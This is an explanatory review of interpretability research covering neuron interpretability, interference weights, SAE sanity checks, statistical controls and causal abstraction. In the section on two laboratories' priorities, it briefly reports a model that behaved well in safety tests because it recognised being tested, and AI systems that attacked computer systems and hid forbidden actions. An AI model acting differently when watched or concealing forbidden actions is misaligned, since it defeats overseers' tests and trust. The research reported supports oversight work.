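A neuron graph is readable only if people can describe its neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata (2026) argued that people can describe most neurons. Cammarata considered each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling each a "pole". In preliminary audits of Qwen3 32B, about 90 per cent of poles had one main job, another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata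 started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing to how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". Because "do it yourself" does not contain the sequence "iy", someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it combined unrelated things.

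The 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the figure as a rough guide.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical study from Goodfire, tested similar ideas on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert neuron activations increased the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9 per cent.

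To find out what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. This makes the edges part of the evidence for a neuron's label, so a faulty edge could also produce a faulty label. The predictions from the finished descriptions are a more independent test:

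- A judge model used the descriptions to tell whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95 per cent accuracy against random text. A vague description could also do well here, since most random passages have nothing to do with a given neuron's subject.
- Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description recovered 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from ablating it. This is harder, because the description has to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token.
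- Text written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The choice of text could affect all these results. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) called for tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. A description that works only on familiar text will be unreliable on unfamiliar text, which is where researchers most need an explanation.

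inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, challenged the sparsity result by testing 23 models. The study kept the 2.9 per cent increase in loss as a limit and measured how many neurons each model needed on a token.

| Dense model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
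| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Goodfire had also excluded from its ablations one MLP that is active on every token. Once inneratom-ai counted that MLP, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with 7.8 per cent in the original result.

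These large numbers are compatible with a 200-neuron circuit for verb agreement. Arora and colleagues set the neurons outside their circuit to average values. Those averages preserve whatever the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next, so the circuit only has to account for the difference between singular and plural. The sparsity tests set the removed neurons to zero, so the remaining ones have to produce the whole prediction.

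### What a neuron adds

Much of the earlier pessimism about neurons came from looking at what activates them. The Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked instead at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. It found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in text about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Its inputs mix computer security with the Bible, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases. An automatic description of when this neuron activates doesn't include "John". The descriptions in the Dallas circuit came from the same source, so some of the 257 neurons might have had clearer roles than their labels indicated.

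The 1 per cent figure measures what a neuron adds at one moment, so it does not show that 99 per cent of neurons contribute only one concept across all text. A neuron could contribute different concepts in different contexts, for instance by adding w in one and −w in another.

To interpret the vectors, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, which translates a direction in a middle layer into related tokens using an average of the model's derivatives over many token positions. Although the neurons are part of the model, their labels depend on this tool, which can make mistakes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that some positions contribute noisy gradients that corrupt the average. They built an improved version of the J-lens that mostly discards the groups of activations with poor readouts.

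Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This makes it easier to compare neurons at the two ends of a long edge. To make the model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, though these neurons generally represented related concepts. Ablating any one of them may therefore have little effect even if the model uses it, as in the earlier examples of redundancy.

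### What features can still add

Even when individual neurons are interpretable, a concept may be spread across several of them. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) found that related concepts, such as the days of the week, share a core group of neurons, while other neurons distinguish one day from another. Suppose neuron A is active for every day of the week, B only for Monday and C only for Tuesday. Monday is then represented by A and B together. A neuron graph would show A and B as separate nodes, whereas a learned feature can represent Monday as one node. The study's method builds each feature from a group of neurons, so a researcher can see which neurons the feature combines.

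Combining units can also improve detection. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that individual neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Some of the information that distinguishes harmful text must therefore lie outside the chosen neurons or in combinations of neurons.

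Neurons also cover only part of a transformer. The residual stream has no nonlinearity that singles out its individual coordinates, and attention heads move information between positions. RelP holds the attention patterns fixed, so a neuron graph made with it, like an ordinary attribution graph, cannot explain why the model attended to a word. Even for the MLP layers, Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the field needs better ways to group and describe them.

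### Weights that connect unrelated features

An attribution graph covers a single prompt, but the model's weights are the same on every prompt, so they can be used for a different check. A list of virtual weights, which are the strengths of the direct connections between units, could in principle describe the whole model.

Superposition makes such a list hard to interpret. If a feature for French words writes along (0.6, 0.8) and a feature for Java code reads along (1, 0), the virtual weight between them is 0.6. This weight may exist only because the model has too few dimensions to keep the two directions perpendicular. If the features are never active together, the weight has no effect, and removing it would not lower the training loss.

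Researchers call a virtual weight between two features an interference weight when it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding these weights was the main reason for studying attribution graphs of single prompts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights connect features that are never active together in millions of tokens. Researchers can use activation statistics to rank large weights lower when the features they connect are rarely active together. But two features can be active together and still have a connection that serves no purpose.

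In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its 1,024 neurons with 4,096 transcoder features, then calculated the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and output logits. This expanded the model to about 331 million weights.

A large weight in the model itself can be pure interference. The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN", but the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight runs straight from an input token to an output token, so the example does not depend on the transcoder.

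### Effectiveness and helpfulness

To separate useful weights from interference, Turner and colleagues measured two properties. A weight's effectiveness estimates how much it changes the model's output probabilities:

effectiveness = ½ · E[Varₚ(a)]

Here, a is the list of amounts the weight adds to each logit, Varₚ is the variance of those amounts when each token counts in proportion to its probability, and E is an average over the text. If one weight adds 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.0001, and another adds 0.2 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.5, their effectiveness is 0.00005 and 0.005. The second weight is 100 times as effective, even though it adds less to the logit.

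A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in loss after removing it. A weight is harmful if removing it lowers the loss. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful and about a thousandth as effective as the best weights from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness moves "E" to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

Raw weights can suggest the wrong mechanism for a feature. One feature is active on line breaks in repeated blocks of computer code, but its largest positive inputs come from token positions, which wrongly suggests that it depends on the place in the text. Position reaches the feature both directly and through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant amount. Attention to earlier code activates the feature, while negative weights stop it from firing on other kinds of white space. Turner and colleagues arrived at this explanation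 because the effectiveness scores pointed to the weights for line breaks and white space.

Raw weight size is sometimes informative. For a feature that detects Chinese text, the largest weights promote pieces of Chinese characters, as one would expect. Across the whole model, though, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. The most effective weights were nearly all helpful, and within each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Among moderately effective weights, effectiveness did not distinguish helpful weights from harmful ones.

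Removing the least effective 70 per cent of weights increased the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85 per cent increased it by 0.07. But the weights that carry 90 per cent of the estimated helpfulness still number about eight million, or 2.43 per cent of the total, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference is not enough to make this model readable, and that researchers probably need better units than its current tokens and features.

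The results come from a tiny model whose loss was still falling when training stopped, and both measures take too much compute to apply directly to the largest models. But the results still affect how to read an edge in any feature graph. An interference weight between two active features has a real effect, which an ablation would confirm, but the model may perform the task despite that edge rather than because of it.

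### Labelling a feature from its weights

Researchers can also use the weights to test a feature's label. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) compares the model's input tokens with the direction an SAE feature reads, and the output tokens with the direction the feature writes. It also calculates how the feature would affect the queries and keys of the next attention layer. If a graph labels a feature "say Austin", the direction the feature writes should raise the logit of "Austin" or closely related tokens. A feature that mainly guides attention might not clearly match any input or output tokens.

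Liu and Deng call a feature "semantic" if its strongest tokens form a coherent group. By this test, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models have a semantic output on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost none do in the early layers, but over half do in the last. The features in the early layers have recognisable input tokens instead. These shares depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng set by hand, although the pattern across layers changed little when they varied the thresholds.

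To test the labels, they ablated 100 semantic features per layer, each on the prompt that activated it most. The median change in the logit of the feature's top token was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for similarly sized features without coherent tokens. The difference is large, but the test favours the semantic features, because subtracting a direction that points towards a token should lower that token's logit, especially near the last layer. The effects are also much larger than most of those Cho and colleagues found for single-token features on ordinary text, probably partly because this test used the strongest prompts.

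This test supports a feature's connection to the output, but not its connections to other features, which also matter. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model. All of these calculations use the model's weights, but the feature's directions still come from a trained dictionary.

### Two laboratories change priorities

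While this work continued, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic moved much of their effort away from reverse-engineering whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) announced the change at Google DeepMind. Nanda and colleagues were disappointed by the progress of the more ambitious work, including their own. Their reasons included persistent SAE errors, and self-repair, which prevents interventions from giving clean results.

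They also thought they had measured the wrong thing. They had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs rebuilt activations with few features, without knowing what level of error would be good enough. They learned more from practical tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built from a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. They still consider SAEs useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

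Their main example of the new approach came from Anthropic. In safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared never to misbehave, partly because it recognised that it was being tested. Researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did not improve on it. The method did not require a full account of the model's computation. Nanda, Engels and colleagues want researchers to judge reverse-engineering by what it achieves on such tasks, though they do not call for an end to it.

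Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic in December 2026. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with studies of model cognition at other levels of detail. Lindsey attributes the change more to new needs than to disappointment with older methods. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which Claude Mythos 5.2 does much better than earlier Claude models, so reading their text may reveal less about what they are doing. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to those decisions.

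## Controls against false findings

An investigator can draw a graph for almost any prompt and usually find an explanation that fits it, so a plausible graph is weak evidence by itself. Neuroscientists made a similar point about brain scans in 2009 by putting a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showing it photographs of people in social situations, and running an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and it found some that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs.

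*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis of a system produces an explanation even though the system lacks the relevant mechanism. Its simplest example is BERT, an early language model from Google, with its trained weights replaced by random ones, so that it had learned nothing. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of this model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

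### Ten thousand edges with no effect

If a researcher tests 10,000 candidate edges, none of which has a real effect, and keeps every edge with a p-value below 0.05, about 500 will pass (10,000 × 0.05). Some of these will look convincing because they join features with related labels. At the same threshold, about 300 million of the six billion feature pairs that Balcells and colleagues considered in GPT-2 small would pass even if none had a real effect.

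The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 10,000 = 0.000005. The chance of keeping any false edge is then at most 5 per cent, but many weak real edges will also miss the threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false edges among those kept. It sorts the p-values and finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most 0.05 × k / 10,000. If k is 100, the threshold is 0.0005.

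Correction matters even when some edges are real. If 100 of the 10,000 edges have an effect and the test detects 80 of them, an uncorrected analysis keeps those 80 and about 495 false ones, so 86 per cent of the edges in the graph are false.

An ablation on a single prompt has no sampling error, because running it again gives the same number. These calculations apply when a researcher claims that an edge holds for prompts of a certain kind after testing only some of them.

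A correction for multiple tests would probably remove the weak correlations in the random BERT. It does not help when an effect is far above chance in a random network as well, or when the researcher has adjusted the explanation to the data. Other controls address those errors:

| Control | False claim it can rule out |
|---|---|
| The same analysis on a model with random weights | The graph shows something the model learned |
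| Random features matched for activity and norm | The effect is specific to the chosen feature |
| Random graphs with the same number of edges | These particular connections account for the behaviour |
| Prompts not used to find the graph | The graph describes a general behaviour |
| Predictions fixed before the intervention | The result confirms the explanation |

### A model with random weights

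To compare a trained model with random ones, a researcher chooses a score for the explanation, repeats the whole analysis on B models with random weights, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random models that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 random models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Reaching the Bonferroni threshold for 10,000 edges would take 199,999 random models, so this test is better suited to a single score for the whole graph than to individual edges.

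*The Dead Salmons* applied the test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 versions with random weights. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so the average activation for a review reflects which words it contains, and a probe can learn that "terrible" goes with bad reviews.

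Other results passed this test. Probes for parts of speech beat the random models in BERT's middle layers. Probes that predict the locations of places from Pythia-160M's activations beat them in the final layers, even though the random versions kept the trained embeddings, which already contain some geographic information. The test measures what the trained layers add, so a layer can fail the test and still contain the information.

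Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several random versions of each. Some versions had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, with or without the trained embeddings. Another used the model's weights from before training.

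For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 features, then used them to judge which marked tokens had activated the features. The scores for the trained and random versions of Pythia-6.9B overlapped. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which they gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so repeated words had different vectors. The SAE features from this control scored close to chance. The score is therefore informative, but a feature can score highly just by responding consistently to a word.

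Features from random models can respond to a particular string regardless of its meaning. One was active on "trainers", whether the text was about people or shoes. Another was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Its automatic description, about people or entities "possessing or having authority over something", sounds like a concept but has little to do with what activates the feature.

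Random layers can preserve sparse structure. If an activation is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of strengths and D contains their directions, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change but z stays the same, so an SAE may still find the sparse structure. In small artificial examples, random nonlinear networks also seemed to preserve this structure or add to it. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation applies to language models.

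The result is compatible with SAEs finding more in trained models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In later layers, features became less tied to single tokens in trained models but not in random ones. Only trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. The gap in scores between trained and random models was also larger for small models, and earlier work on one-layer transformers found that such scores separated trained models from random ones.

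The same caution applies to graphs. A random transformer's residual stream would carry "Stark" from layer to layer, so its graph could contain a chain of "Stark" features whose edges pass an ablation test. These edges would represent real effects, but they would not show a learned computation. Comparing graphs therefore requires a property that training changes, such as the density of connections, which Farnik and colleagues found to be lower in trained models.

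### Random features

Researchers can randomise the model to test whether a finding depends on what the model learned, or randomise the dictionary to test whether it depends on what the SAE learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the dictionary in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, mainly on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In one version, they fixed the feature directions at random values and trained the rest of the SAE normally. In another, the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

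The second version nearly matched fully trained SAEs. It scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. The editing test copies some feature strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says people there speak French.

However, these directions are only partly random, because a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach about 0.6 with almost any other direction (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). With fully fixed directions, the editing score fell to 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 for trained SAEs, so learning the directions does help. Random directions still do surprisingly well, perhaps because the test trains a mask to choose which features to copy, and a dictionary of 73,728 features offers many combinations.

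Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them, but a BatchTopK SAE recovered only three features while explaining about two thirds of the variance. With more realistic frequencies, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other three types of SAE recovered 7 to 9 per cent. They present their results as a criticism of the usual metrics, not of SAEs in general. They did not test transcoders, so it is unclear how far the results apply to attribution graphs.

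The control for a particular graph, as for a single dependency, is an equally large edit to another feature that is active on the same token and about as common in ordinary text. The size of an edit is the feature's strength times the norm of its direction, so removing a transcoder feature with a strength of 4 and a decoder norm of 0.5 is as large an edit as removing one with a strength of 2 and a norm of 1. Suppose that ablating "Texas" lowers the logit of "Austin" by 1.2. If ablating matched features lowers it by 1.1 on average, the result is little evidence of an effect specific to "Texas". Poor matching can instead make a feature seem more important than it is. In Causal Concept Graphs, for example, many of the random features had no outgoing edges and so could not have any effect.

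### Random graphs, new prompts and fixed predictions

A graph can also have high faithfulness because many graphs of the same size would. Suppose a circuit of 100 edges has a faithfulness of 0.6, and 30 of 999 random graphs with 100 edges do at least as well. By the same formula as before, the p-value is (1 + 30)/1,000, or 0.031.

Comparing a discovered graph with random graphs is too easy a test if they match only in number of edges. Most random sets of edges contain no complete path from the prompt to the output, so they fail whatever the model does. A fairer comparison also matches the number of edges between each pair of layers and requires every random graph to connect the prompt to the output. Even this favors the discovered graph, because the researcher searched for the best graph but drew the others at random. Running the same search on a random model shows how well a graph can score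 when there is no learned mechanism to find.

Searching for the largest effects also tends to exaggerate them, which testing on new prompts can reveal. Suppose the measured effects of 10,000 edges are pure noise, and a researcher keeps the ten largest. Those ten will average about 3.4 standard errors above zero on the original prompts, but close to zero on new ones. Arora and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their neuron circuits on separate prompts. If the new prompts follow the same template, though, the graph may still depend on that template.

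Fixing predictions in advance prevents researchers from choosing the test after seeing the result. If a researcher tries ten independent combinations of steering strength and layer and reports the best, the chance of at least one false success at the 5 per cent level is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels before intervening, but the interventions in *Circuit Tracing* used the range of layers with the largest effect. A prediction should therefore state the strength, the layers and the expected answer. Sarkar and Deka pre-registered a test of growth rates, and it failed. If they had chosen the threshold afterwards, readers might never have learned of the failure. *The Dead Salmons* does not require fixed predictions for exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

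### Several circuits in one network

Two graphs can pass the same tests and still contradict each other. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the available evidence determines it uniquely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the usual tests make explanations identifiable, using networks small enough to check every possibility.

Méloux and colleagues studied a network that computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible circuit with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate that fitted its activations, and found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

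The same neuron can get more than one gate label because its activation can take many values, while a gate's output is only on or off. The label therefore depends on the threshold we choose for "on". For example, a neuron that averages two binary inputs has an activation of 0, 0.5 or 1, so it computes OR with a threshold of 0.25 and AND with a threshold of 0.75.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations, counted as labelled circuits, rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one. The final layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros and ones contained 3,209 valid circuits. Some of these circuits may differ only in parts that don't affect the output, and tiny networks may not be a good guide to language models. But Méloux and colleagues argue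 that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks has to show why.

*The Dead Salmons* gives a simpler example. An input X is 0 or 1, nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is A OR B. If ablation sets nodes to 0, A alone, B alone, and A and B together are all perfectly faithful circuits. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B.

| Test | Network's output | Prediction from A alone | Prediction from B alone | Prediction from A and B |
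|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, then set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, then set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both nodes passes all three tests. Adding interventions can rule out explanations but never restore one already ruled out, so it is the natural remedy for redundancy. In a large network, however, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates. *The Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all the remaining explanations and the tests they passed.

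Whether an explanation must be unique depends on what it is for. Méloux and colleagues note that a pragmatist may accept any explanation that predicts and controls behaviour well enough. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Two graphs from different SAE training runs may likewise describe much the same computation in different units. But someone who needs to know whether the model looked up "Austin" or derived it from "Texas" cannot accept two graphs that disagree on this.

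### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction offers a stricter standard for claiming that a network carries out an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a common language for interpretability, partly to avoid "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings. The researcher writes down an algorithm with intermediate variables and matches each variable to part of the network. The match is good if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing its matched part of the network.

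The usual test is an interchange intervention. Suppose that the algorithm is

state = the state containing the city  
answer = the capital of that state

The base prompt contains "Dallas" and the source prompt contains "Oakland". If the algorithm runs on the base prompt but takes the value of "state" from the source prompt, it outputs "Sacramento". The researcher runs the network on the base prompt, sets the part matched to "state" to its value from the source prompt, and checks whether the network also outputs "Sacramento". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs on which the two outputs match.

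A variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first re-express the activation h with a reversible function φ, called an alignment map. They swap one part of φ(h) and convert the result back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(the "state" part of φ(source), the rest of φ(base))

DAS, which Makelov and colleagues used to find a misleading direction, learns a φ that only rotates the activation.

This test is stricter than circuit faithfulness, but Méloux and colleagues found that it doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. They tried two algorithms on the XOR network, each a different combination of AND, OR and NOT. Both achieved perfect interchange accuracy, with a total of 159 different matches between variables and neurons. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related general point that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each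 variable.

### When any algorithm fits

The definition doesn't require φ to be a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if φ can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs produce different activations, and that every layer has some activation leading to each possible output. The network must also have enough room to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

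The reason is that φ can itself compute the algorithm's intermediate step. Each prompt produces a different activation, so φ can map the Dallas prompt's activation to "Texas" in one coordinate and encode which prompt it was in the others. The swap changes "Texas" to "California" but leaves the other coordinates encoding the Dallas prompt, a combination that never occurs naturally. Nothing determines which activation this combination should correspond to, so φ⁻¹ can map it to one that makes the model answer "Sacramento". The test then succeeds even if the model never represents states as a separate step.

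The theorem shows only that such a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also trained some. They used Pythia models and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver's name came first or second. With non-linear maps, interchange accuracy reached 100 per cent in models with random weights. The maps also fitted the algorithm to models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which cannot do the task even after training.

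A powerful map can solve the task itself, using information about the names and their order that even models with random weights carry. Sutter and colleagues exposed this problem by testing random-weight models. Measuring accuracy on held-out examples of the same kind as the training examples did not reveal it.

### Restricting the map

One response is to allow only simple maps, so that a model can fail the test and passing it is informative. In the Pythia experiment, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. But the result then depends on an assumption about how models store information. A linear map may miss a variable that the model stores non-linearly, while an unrestricted map can find one that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

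The architecture gives some reason to prefer linear maps. Apart from rescaling, attention heads and MLP neurons begin by reading the residual stream along fixed directions, so information stored along a direction is available to them in one step. Empirical evidence also supports linear maps. In 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported no known case in which a pretrained large language model represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. Some language model features need several dimensions, but a linear map can handle these if the swapped part has enough dimensions.

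Sutter and colleagues are less confident because there is evidence that models encode some concepts non-linearly. The two positions are compatible, since a model might encode information that it never uses as a variable. Researchers who used probes never settled a similar argument about how complex a probe could be before it learned the task itself. A practical compromise is to choose the class of maps in advance, fit it to trained and random models, and report how accuracy changes with the map's complexity.

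An SAE further restricts the map by fixing the candidate directions in advance, but the editing scores for random dictionaries suggest that a large dictionary partly offsets this restriction.

Linearity alone is not enough to rule out false findings either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding to a language model a neuron g that records whether the subject is a man (−1) or a woman (1) but affects nothing. Another direction, n, determines whether the next verb is singular (−1) or plural (1). Someone might propose the false algorithm that women take plural verbs and men take singular ones.

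The linear map φ(g, n) = (g, n − g) ties gender, g, to number, n. It sends the state for "The man next to the counter" from (−1, −1) to (−1, 0). Replacing the first coordinate with its value from "The woman next to the counter" gives (1, 0), which converts back to (1, 1). The verb therefore changes from "is" to "are", as the false algorithm predicts. This resembles the dormant-pathway illusion, except that the model always uses n. *Parasite Features* reports that DAS with linear maps finds such features in real models, for both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

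In the imagined case, the mistake shows up on an ordinary prompt. After "The woman next to the counter", the unedited model predicts "is", while the algorithm predicts "are". But if every woman in the test prompts were part of a plural subject and every man were a singular subject, the model and the algorithm would agree on all of them. The prompts therefore have to vary gender and number separately.
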